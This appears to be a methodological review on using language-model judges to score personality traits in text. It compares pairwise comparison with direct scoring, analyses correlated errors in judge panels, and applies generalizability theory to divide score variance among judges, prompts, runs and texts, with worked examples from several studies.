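A forced choice produces a winner even when neither text contains evidence about the trait. Suppose many diaries in a study contain no evidence about neuroticism, and the judge picks the longer of two such diaries 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then places them as far apart as two diaries where the judge picks the more neurotic one 75% of the time. More comparisons make the estimate more precise, but it still measures length rather than neuroticism. With direct scores, the judge could give both diaries a 3 or mark the trait as impossible to assess.

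Allowing ties helps only if the judge uses them. GPT-5 could call a tie in Landesberg's 7,000 comparisons but did so in only 3.9% of them. It is safer to ask first, for each text separately, whether it contains any evidence about the trait, and then compare only the texts that do.

### A comparison-based measure of chatbot traits

None of these experiments scored personality traits. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, did use comparisons to measure traits, but for a different purpose. They trained chatbots to adopt characters such as a sarcastic or a loving assistant and wanted to know which traits each chatbot had come to prefer. The procedure has four steps:

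1. The chatbot receives two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". Its instructions are to adopt one of them without saying which.
2. It answers a real user's message.
3. A judge model reads the answer and names the trait that the chatbot chose.
4. The chosen trait counts as the winner, and 25,000 such results produce an Elo rating for every trait.

The ratings changed in sensible ways. For instance, training a chatbot to care about human flourishing made it less likely to choose arrogance. The researchers also trained three different models to have the same characters, and the average rank correlation between the models' trait ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

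The judge sees one answer and decides which of two trait names fits it better, but never compares two texts. The ratings so obtained rank traits within one chatbot, while a researcher who scores diaries needs to rank texts on one trait. If sarcasm is easier to recognize than patience, the judge may also name sarcasm too often, which would raise its rating. The method therefore can't show whether pairwise comparison or direct scoring measures a trait better.

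An experiment on traits would have to give both formats the same number of calls. With 200 diaries, comparing 2,000 pairs in both orders takes 4,000 calls, enough to rate each diary directly 20 times. The researcher could then check both sets of scores against human ratings, separately for diaries that reveal a lot about the trait and diaries that reveal little. If comparison still matched the human ratings of the revealing diaries better than the averaged direct ratings did, the reason would probably be that it orders them more accurately.

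## Tests of judge panels and their shared errors

Instead of asking one model repeatedly, researchers can pool the scores or votes of several models. In most tests, such a panel did little better than its best member. Pooling should cancel the judges' individual errors only where those errors differ, and current models share many of them. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with an agreed answer, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. The few studies that pooled trait scores suggest that the gains for traits are also modest.

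### What averaging cancels

Suppose three judges rate a diary for extraversion. The writer describes a week of parties that was unusual for her, and all three judges score it as if it were typical. Each judge also makes an error of its own. The invented figures show how many points each score is above the correct score.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
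| Own error | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total error | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +1.0 |

Averaging removes the judges' individual errors but leaves the error they share. The average is closer to the right score than judge A's score, but farther from it than B's and C's.

If the shared error were one point for every diary, the researcher could simply subtract it. Shared errors that vary from text to text do more harm, because they change the ranking. The correlation between the judges' errors, *r*, shows how large they are. If *k* judges have equal error variances and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, then

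error variance of the average = error variance of one judge × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With unrelated errors, *r* is 0 and the variance falls to 1/*k* of its original size. With correlated errors, the panel is only as good as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 2.3 here.

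| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.20 | *r* = 0.44 | *r* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 32 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The formula requires the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their scores. Two excellent judges have highly correlated scores because both follow the trait. A researcher needs a criterion to find their errors.

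### The case for diverse panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones from different companies. They compared a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, then the usual choice. In one test, the judges decided whether a chatbot's answer to a factual question contained the reference answer, and the panel voted. The table shows agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) on three sets of questions.

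| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4, at less than a seventh of the cost. But it beat its own best member by only 0.014 and 0.004 on the first two sets, and did slightly worse on the third. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline on this task. Instructing it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which removes most of the panel's lead.

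In a second test, the judges compared the answers of nine chatbots with those of a baseline model, and the researchers ranked the chatbots by the results. The panel's ranking was closer than any single judge's to the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of answers. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, was 0.78 for the panel, 0.73 for Haiku, its best member, and 0.67 for GPT-4. This means that the panel put 32 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the same order as the users did, compared with 31 for Haiku and 30 for GPT-4.

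The panel's errors varied less from chatbot to chatbot than those of its members. On a set of harder questions, Verga and colleagues calculated how far each judge overstated or understated each chatbot's accuracy. These errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On another set, each judge scored its own answers most generously. Researchers who score traits in chatbot text could have a similar problem if a judge scores its own writing differently from that of other models, and a panel would reduce it.

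### Nine judges and 32 judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a larger panel contains. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They completed four tasks of 1,000 items each, three of them on language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether a statement follows from a given sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The fourth task used RewardBench's pairs of chatbot answers.

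| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | +0.2 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | −6.5 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | −2.5 |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | −2.8 |

If the same nine judges had made independent errors, their majority vote on MNLI would have been right about 94% of the time. But all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them, so unanimity was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

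Kohli picked the best judge using the same answers used to test it, which slightly inflates that judge's score. But with 1,000 items, chance can't explain a gap of 6.5 points. A more serious limitation is that the judges could only choose among two or three labels. On ambiguous items, an answer counted as an error may be one that 40 of the 100 people also gave.

Li, Yu and Li (2026) addressed this second problem in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*. They had 32 models judge 1,000 items from each of the same three inference datasets. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The researchers then compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, and calculated how many randomly chosen people would come as close to the human shares as the 32 judges did. The result was 2.3 people for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for AlphaNLI.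 They estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

Li and colleagues also tested a different group of 32 models on the toxicity of 1,000 online comments, a task closer to trait scoring. This panel was worth only 1.5 people. This can happen if, for example, 60% of people call a comment toxic but all 32 judges do. The panel's shares are then 100% toxic and 0% not toxic instead of 60% and 40%, with a squared error of 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. A single random person also gives an all-or-nothing answer, with an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72, or 0.48. The panel is therefore worth 0.48/0.32, or 1.5 people. Judges that rate toxicity on a scale could give such a comment a middling score, so this result applies more to counting labels than to averaging ratings.

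### Where shared errors come from

Choosing judges from different companies reduces their shared errors only slightly. In Kohli's panel, errors on MNLI correlated at about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9. Having the judges write out their reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

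Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied pairs of models rather than panels, but on a much larger scale. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. On the second leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers.

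Models' accuracy mattered more to how often they shared errors than whether they came from the same developer. According to the regression for the second leaderboard, two models from different companies give the same wrong answer 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. A researcher who picks the most accurate judges available may therefore also pick those with the most similar errors.

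Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, a task that resembles direct trait scoring. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, then correlated these differences across pairs of models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was 0.65. By the formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones.

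That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the human rating contains error too. If the person rated a résumé one point too low, every model's rating looks one point too high. If two judges make unrelated errors and the human rating has the same error variance as each judge, the judges' differences from the human rating will still correlate at 0.50. Li and colleagues found signs of this effect when they varied the number of human labels per item. By one of their measures, which counts how many different patterns the judges' errors form, the 32 judges were worth 6.5 people on AlphaNLI with 100 labels per item but only 4.3 with five. A short personality questionnaire is also a noisy criterion, so it will make trait judges seem to share more errors than they do.

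Models can also share errors because they read the same prompt. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether judges of a different design would make different errors. They compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The judges applied rubrics to essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and dialogues, making 5,003 judgments in total.

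The researchers examined 84 graded-scale judgments in which Jev was confident but wrong. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of them, compared with an expected 50% if their errors had been independent. The human raters had disagreed with each other on many of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

The largest shared error was on essays by English learners. The human raters put 36% of their scores in the top two levels, while none of these four models put more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the judges' rubrics didn't state. If so, adding those conventions to the rubrics would reduce the error more than adding another judge.

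A second probability model, Perplexity's Decider, did much better on the essays. It matched the human score exactly in 51% of cases, about as often as one human rater matches the others, while the three language models did so in 14% to 30%. A judge like this makes different errors, but adding it to three judges that are all too strict will usually still leave the median too low. Across all the datasets, a panel's median score never reliably beat the score of its most accurate member. This remained true when the language models read the whole rubric at once, reasoned for longer or were replaced by more expensive versions.

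### Better than the average judge or better than the best

For numerical scores, averaging comes with a guarantee:

squared error of the mean score = average squared error of the judges − average squared distance of the judges from their mean

Suppose the right score is 3.0 and three judges give 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Their squared errors average 0.92. Their mean is 3.5, and their squared distances from it average 0.67. Subtracting 0.67 from 0.92 gives 0.25, the squared error of the mean. Because squared distances can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the judges' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever the judges disagree. But the mean may not beat the best judge, and here it only ties with two of the three.

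Whether a panel looks useful can depend on what it is compared with. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5%. Their combined vote reached 72.0%, which was 4.5 points better than the average but only 0.2 points better than the best judge. Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, which wasn't on it, although Kohli describes their work as a comparison with the average judge. Their figures for individual members also show only a small gain over the best one.

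This also helps explain why Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a gain from averaging three models' ratings of sentiment and toxicity. By the arithmetic, averaging should improve on a typical judge, even if it improves little or not at all on the best one.

Their judges also gave ratings rather than votes, and averaging ratings keeps information that a majority vote loses. If three judges rate a text 3, 3 and 4, the majority vote is 3 and the mean is 3.33, which is closer to a human average of 3.4. Part of any gain on a seven-point scale may therefore come from finer resolution, which a single judge can also provide by rating on a 0–100 scale.

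Whether a mean beats the best judge depends on how much worse the other judges are and how similar their errors are. With two judges, the mean has a smaller error variance than the better one only if the weaker judge's typical error stays below a limit:

| Correlation between errors | Largest error of the weaker judge, relative to the better one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times |
| 0.44 | 1.35 times |
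| 0.80 | 1.11 times |

Averaging the scores of two equally good judges always helps, though only slightly when their correlation is 0.80. Adding a clearly weaker judge usually makes the average worse.

A panel is still useful to a researcher who doesn't know which judge is best. In the tests by Verga and colleagues, Haiku was the best member on two sets of questions and Command R on the third, while the panel was first or second every time. Finding the best judge for a trait takes human ratings. A researcher without them can use a panel or, realistically, choose one model by reputation, and GPT-4's results show how that choice can go wrong.

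### Panels that score personality

The most favorable evidence for panels comes from Wright and colleagues' study of streams of thought and video diaries. The seven models they used gave different results, and the average score agreed with self-report more strongly than any single model's did. The scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health outcomes.

Several of the same researchers then used this approach to measure psychological problems. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 people recorded a diary entry of about one minute each day for at least two weeks. The diaries came from the same sample as those in the earlier study. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each transcript from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, among them negative affectivity,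 detachment and antagonism.

The researchers averaged the six models' scores because the earlier study had found the average more robust. For differences between people, the correlation with daily self-reports averaged 0.42, ranging from 0.32 to 0.61. This is close to the usual agreement between people's descriptions of their own problems and descriptions by others who know them. For day-to-day changes within a person, the correlation averaged 0.28. Ringwald and colleagues name GPT-5 as the best single model. The 0.42 is for the average of all six models, so it shows that a panel can work well but not how much the other five added to GPT-5.

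The diaries also illustrate a kind of shared error that no choice of models can remove. The antagonism the models detected was milder than what people reported in the questionnaires, with less narcissism and impulsiveness. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't bring up such behavior when they talk about their day, though they admit to it when asked. Every judge is given the same diary, so adding a seventh or eighth model would not supply the missing information.

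*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) gives figures for single models and for their average. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored 1,214 Italian Facebook users, who also filled in a ten-item questionnaire, from two years of posts. The researchers ran each model ten times on each year of posts and averaged the scores. The table shows rank correlations, adjusted for sex and age.

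| Trait | Between the models | Gemini and self-report | GPT-4o and self-report | Average of both and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Averaging the two models' ratings raised the correlation by at most 0.01 over the better model. The formula for adding up facet ratings predicts this when applied to two judges. For extraversion, it gives (0.21 + 0.22) / √(2 + 2 × 0.83), or 0.22, and its predictions for the other traits are also within about 0.01 of the results. Even with an unlimited number of models that agree this closely, the correlation for extraversion would reach only about 0.24.

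Adding a second year of posts improved agreement with self-report slightly more than adding a second model. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation with self-report was 0.14 for one model and one year of posts, 0.15 with two models, 0.16 with two years and 0.17 with both. One model's scores from different years correlated less than two models' scores from the same year, so the second year added more new information than the second model did. A researcher with a limited budget may do better to collect more text than to add judges.

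Both models also rated the users as much less agreeable and conscientious than the users rated themselves. Averaging can't correct a bias that the models share. For conscientiousness, the average of all the models' scores was off by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, hardly better than random guesses (2.05). Marengo and colleagues note that the prompt labeled the scale points differently from the questionnaire, which may have caused part of the gap.

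The two models agreed with each other far more than with the self-reports, but not all of this extra agreement is error. Their extraversion scores still correlate at about 0.82 after controlling for self-report. If all of that shared variation were error, the two models would be equivalent to 1.1 independent judges. But some users may come across as more extraverted online than they consider themselves, and both models' scores may reflect this. A researcher measuring trait expression should count that as a success. The effective number of judges therefore depends on the criterion, and no study has calculated it for traits using human readers' ratings of the same texts as the criterion.

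Nagao and colleagues used a second model as a check instead of averaging the two models' scores. Agreement between two judges shows that a result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but it can't reveal errors that both models make.

### Means, medians and learned weights

A plain mean of judges' scores gives more influence to judges whose scores vary more. If one judge's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and another's 5, ranking texts by the mean mostly follows the first judge's ranking. Researchers who want to rank texts can avoid this by standardizing each judge's scores before averaging.

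The median of the judges' scores protects against a single judge that goes badly wrong, for example by reading the scale backward. When no judge does, the median is less precise than the mean. With three judges and independent, normally distributed errors, its error variance is about 35% larger. Neither the median nor the mean protects against an error that most of the panel shares.

Kohli found that giving better judges more weight made little difference. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, which requires some items whose correct answers are known, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and left it unchanged on the other three tasks. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, did better than a plain vote on AlphaNLI (89.5% compared with 88.7%) but worse on MNLI (70.7% compared with 72.0%). When most judges make the same mistake,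 such a method can count that mistake as the correct answer.

For comparisons, Qian and colleagues developed a version of the Bradley-Terry model that learns how much to trust each judge. It divides the gap between two texts' positions by a number *σ* that belongs to the judge:

P(judge picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((*u*_A − *u*_B)/*σ*))

A judge with a small *σ* gives clear and consistent preferences, so its comparisons have more influence on the ranking. A large *σ* means the judge's preferences fit the common ranking poorly. The procedure estimates the positions and every judge's *σ* together, without human ratings.

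The researchers tested it with their panel of eight small models on news summaries. The table shows rank correlations with human scores.

| Quality | Best overall judge alone (Gemma-2-9B) | Panel, equal weights | Panel, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Fluency | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Relevance | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
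| Average | 0.504 | 0.494 | 0.505 |

Learned weights made up for the weak judges, but the panel only matched Gemma alone. This is still useful, because a researcher without human scores wouldn't have known to choose Gemma. The more accurate judges tended to get higher weights, with a correlation of 0.72 between a judge's 1/*σ* and its accuracy.

The weights were even more closely related to how rarely a judge's preferences formed cycles (0.90), so they mainly reflect consistency. A judge that always favors the longer text could therefore get a large weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most of the panel can remain in the final ranking.

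Researchers who have human ratings can use them to choose the panel members instead. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced up to two of them. In all eight cases they tested, at least one replacement improved both the accuracy of the majority vote and the diversity of the errors. The swaps that favored diversity raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models removed had ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. A less accurate judge with unusual errors may therefore improve a panel more than a more accurate judge that makes the same mistakes as the other members.

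However, Li and colleagues chose and evaluated these panels on the same items, and with thousands of possible swaps, some will look better by luck. A trait researcher who selects judges this way should test both the panel and the best single judge on separate texts.

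## Studies that divide score variance by source

A trait score can change when a researcher switches to another judge, rewords the prompt or runs the same prompt again. Studies of panels measure only the effect of switching judges, and most agreement statistics also cover one source of error at a time. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variation in scores among all these sources at once. A researcher can then work out whether to use additional model calls for more judges, more prompts or more runs. Since 2025, several studies have applied the theory to language models, mostly to judgments of essays, company documents and chatbot answers, but none scored the Big Five.

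### From a table of scores to variance components

The researcher first decides what the scores should tell apart, which could be texts, the people who wrote them or the chatbots that generated them. The researcher then lists the measurement conditions that would be equally acceptable, such as four judge models and three wordings of the prompt. (The theory calls each kind of condition a facet, but this report uses that word only for narrow traits.) Kishore (2026) warns in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that a rewording must not change what the prompt measures. Two extraversion prompts are different instruments if only one of them mentions leadership.

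In a crossed design, every judge scores every text under every prompt. The simplest version has two judges and one prompt, as in this invented example for extraversion:

| Diary | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

The variation in these eight scores comes from differences between diaries, differences in the judges' strictness, and a residual. With two judges, the variance between diaries is the covariance of their scores, here 1.00, because only differences that both judges pick up make their scores rise and fall together. The residual variance is 1.33, which is the average variance of one judge's scores (2.33) minus the 1.00 that the judges share. Judge B's average is one point higher than judge A's, so the two averages have a variance of 0.50. The residual alone would produce 0.33 of that (1.33 divided by the four diaries), which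 leaves 0.17 for strictness.

The residual mixes two kinds of error. If judge A gives diary 3 a 2, it may consistently rate that diary as reserved, or it may have given the low score by chance. Separating the two requires repeated runs, with a new reply generated each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), the service handling the calls had stored earlier replies and at first returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

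### Projecting reliability for other designs

A D-study, short for decision study, uses the components to predict how reliable a different design would be. Suppose a larger study of extraversion scores finds these components:

| Component | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 0.50 | Differences that all judges and prompts pick up |
| Text by judge | 0.20 | Judges rank the texts differently |
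| Text by prompt | 0.05 | Prompt wordings rank the texts differently |
| Residual | 0.25 | Treated here as variation from run to run |

If the researcher averages several scores for each text, the reliability of the resulting ranking is

generalizability coefficient = texts / (texts + text by judge / judges + text by prompt / prompts + residual / calls)

where "calls" is the number of scores averaged for each text. For four runs of one judge, this gives 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25/4), or 0.62.

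| Design | Calls per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one prompt, one run | 1 | 0.50 |
| One judge, one prompt, four runs | 4 | 0.62 |
| One judge, four prompts, one run each | 4 | 0.65 |
| Four judges, one prompt, one run each | 4 | 0.75 |
| Four judges, each with its own prompt | 4 | 0.80 |
| One judge, one prompt, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 0.67 |

Four judges with one run each do better than any number of runs of a single judge, because repeated runs reduce only the residual variance. Giving each of the four judges a different prompt wording adds another 0.05 without adding runs.

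Strictness does not appear in this formula because it doesn't affect the ranking. It does matter when scores have to meet a cutoff or match those from another study, and the dependability coefficient is used for those cases. Its denominator also includes the variance in strictness between judges, divided by the number of judges, and the variance in strictness between prompts, divided by the number of prompts. If the variance between judges is 0.20 and prompts don't differ in strictness, dependability is 0.42 for one call and 0.70 for four judges. When only one kind of condition varies, such as the judge, the two coefficients are the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the intraclass correlation.

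### Why repeated runs look so reliable

Kishore's tutorial shows how misleading agreement between runs can be. In its example, three models score 120 English learners' written requests to a professor for more time. Each model scores every request five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric. The 7,200 scores are simulated, so the variance components are illustrations rather than estimates for real models.

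| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Texts | 67.5% |
| Text by model | 9.5% |
| Text by prompt | 3.2% |
| Text by model by prompt | 4.5% |
| Strictness of models, prompts and their combinations | 8.6% |
| Run-to-run variation and other error | 6.7% |

Five runs of the same model with the same prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But agreement would also be high if the model misread a request the same way every time. Agreement between runs therefore counts the variance in the first four rows as signal, which gives 84.7 / (84.7 + 6.7), or 0.93. Only the variance in the first row would carry over to another model and prompt, which gives 67.5 / (84.7 + 6.7), or 0.74.

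Averaging the five runs raises the coefficient only to 0.78. Averaging four calls spread over two prompts and two models gives 0.88, and averaging one call for each of the 12 combinations gives 0.93. If the researcher makes claims only about these three models, the text-by-model component counts as signal, and the coefficient for the 12 calls becomes 0.98.

Projections from a few judges are rough, however. With three models, the estimate for model strictness was 0.077, with a 95% interval of 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore suggests using six to ten prompt wordings, which are easier to add than models.

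Real judges can vary much more from run to run than the simulated ones. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older models score two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per answer. The intraclass correlation across runs was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so chance accounted for 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores. Yagubyan also reports that noise made up 44.7% of the variance for both judges together. This is higher than the figure for either judge, so it probably includes differences between the judges or between the two answers to a question.

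Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, makes runs more alike. When the two models compared answers in pairs, on average 13.3% and 13.9% of runs went against the majority verdict. At a temperature of zero, these shares fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Some of these reversals may reflect order bias, because the order of the answers varied between runs. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a temperature of zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. At that temperature, a judge that gives a 3 a probability of 0.51 and a 4 a probability of 0.49 will nearly always answer 3.

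### How much of a score comes from the text

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different providers score 1,946 conference calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions, on 13 qualities, including sentiment and integrity. All models received the same prompts and ran at a temperature of zero. On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between texts that the models agreed on, and 33.4% came from differences in how strictly the models scored. The remaining 32.2% came from models' disagreements about particular texts and noise.

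The averages hide large differences between qualities. The last two columns show the coefficients for the average of all seven models.

| Quality | Variance due to text | Ranking | Absolute level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Integrity | 13% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Share of specific words | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average of all 13 | 34% | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Integrity, one of five aspects of company culture in the study, is closer to a personality trait than sentiment is. Only 13% of the variance in a single model's integrity scores is due to the text (a dependability of 0.13). Seven models together rank the calls fairly well, but another seven would not reproduce the scores themselves.

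The poor result for specific words is surprising because the prompt gave an exact rule: count names, dates, amounts and similar items, and divide by the number of words. But the models miscounted the words, with totals ranging from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the average correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. A trait rubric should therefore leave calculations like the share of words that are "I" or "me" to a script.

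A rule for missing evidence can also lead judges to disagree. The prompt for political risk included an instruction to answer zero if the managers made no explicit reference to it. Two models gave zero to more than 99% of the calls, while the other five found some political risk in 12% to 42% of them. Nagao and colleagues' rule of giving a 3 for weak evidence could have the same effect if judges disagree about what counts as weak.

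The models' stated confidence did not help identify the better scores. When both models in a pair were at or above their usual confidence, the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48.

Newer models agree more with each other. Boustanifar and Mansouri used OpenAI and Google models from September 2026 to repeat three measures on 250 calls. The correlation between the two providers' scores rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment, from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers, and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the share of specific words.

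### When the thing measured is a person

A psychologist who scores diaries usually wants to know about the writer, so differences between one writer's entries count as error. The choice of entry may add more error to the score than the judge does.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) measured the writing skill of 30 university students of Chinese. Each student wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained human raters and seven models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, scored the texts from 0 to 6. The table shows the variance components that affect how the students rank on the emails.

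| Component | Human raters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Student by email | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Student by rater | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Residual | 0.088 | 0.396 |

For the models, the largest component of score variance is the interaction between student and email, because students who did well on one email often did less well on the other. If the researcher only needs two models to agree about the same email, this component counts as signal and the coefficient is 0.651. If the score should also hold for another email by the same student, the coefficient falls to 0.289. The corresponding values for human raters are 0.850 and 0.535.

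Given these components, four emails scored by one model would give a coefficient of 0.60, while one email scored by four models would give 0.39. Similarly, Marengo and colleagues found that a second year of Facebook posts helped slightly more than a second judge. With two stories, two emails and two raters, Song and colleagues project 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for models. The sample is small and the models are old, so the gap between humans and models may be narrower today.

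### When the thing measured is a chatbot's character

Researchers who want to know how extraverted a chatbot is can average the scores of many texts that it wrote. Suppose the texts in the earlier D-study came from many chatbots. Of the 0.50 for texts, 0.10 comes from differences between chatbots and 0.40 from differences between texts by the same chatbot. Of the 0.20 for text by judge, 0.04 comes from judges' consistent opinions of particular chatbots, and 0.16 concerns single texts. The other components also concern single texts. The coefficient for ranking the chatbots is then:

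| Design | Calls per chatbot | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One text, one judge | 1 | 0.10 |
| 40 texts, one judge | 40 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited texts, one judge | Unlimited | 0.71 |
| 40 texts, ten for each of four judges | 40 | 0.76 |
| 40 texts, all scored by four judges | 160 | 0.81 |

A single score gives almost no information about the chatbot, though it was moderately reliable for the text. Averaging over many texts removes nearly all the error except the judge's tendency to score that chatbot higher or lower than other judges do. With one judge, the reliability coefficient therefore cannot exceed 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or 0.71, where 0.10 is the variance between chatbots and 0.04 is the variance from that tendency.

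Anand measured this ceiling for the quality of chatbot answers. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). On questions from MT-Bench, a common chatbot test, the coefficient was 0.46 with 30 questions and one judge, and its ceiling was 0.60. The ceiling depends on which judges the researcher considers acceptable. When Anand dropped a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, the ceiling rose to 0.80.

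The ceiling also depends on what counts as a system. It fell from 0.60 to 0.40 when Anand treated the 14 models, rather than the 42 configurations, as the systems being measured. More than half of the variance between systems on MT-Bench had come from differences between configurations of the same model. A researcher who measures a chatbot's character likewise has to decide whether that character belongs to the model alone or to the model with a particular system prompt.

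Pairwise comparisons had a much higher ceiling, 0.99. Four judges compared each system with the same baseline chatbot in both orders, and they agreed almost completely on which systems beat it most often. This analysis covers only 11 systems, but even the lower end of the ceiling's 95% interval, 0.93, is above the nine judges' ceilings with direct scores. Being shown first raised a system's win rate by 8.6 percentage points.

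### Judge offsets

A judge's offset is how far its average score lies above or below the panel's. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 80 MT-Bench questions and score all the answers, including their own. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, judge offsets contributed a variance of 0.43, questions 0.39 and the residual 0.83, so offsets make up about a quarter of the variance in a single score. Averaging one judge's scores over all 80 questions divides the question and residual variances by 80 but leaves the offset variance unchanged, so the offset makes up 97% of the variance in the average.

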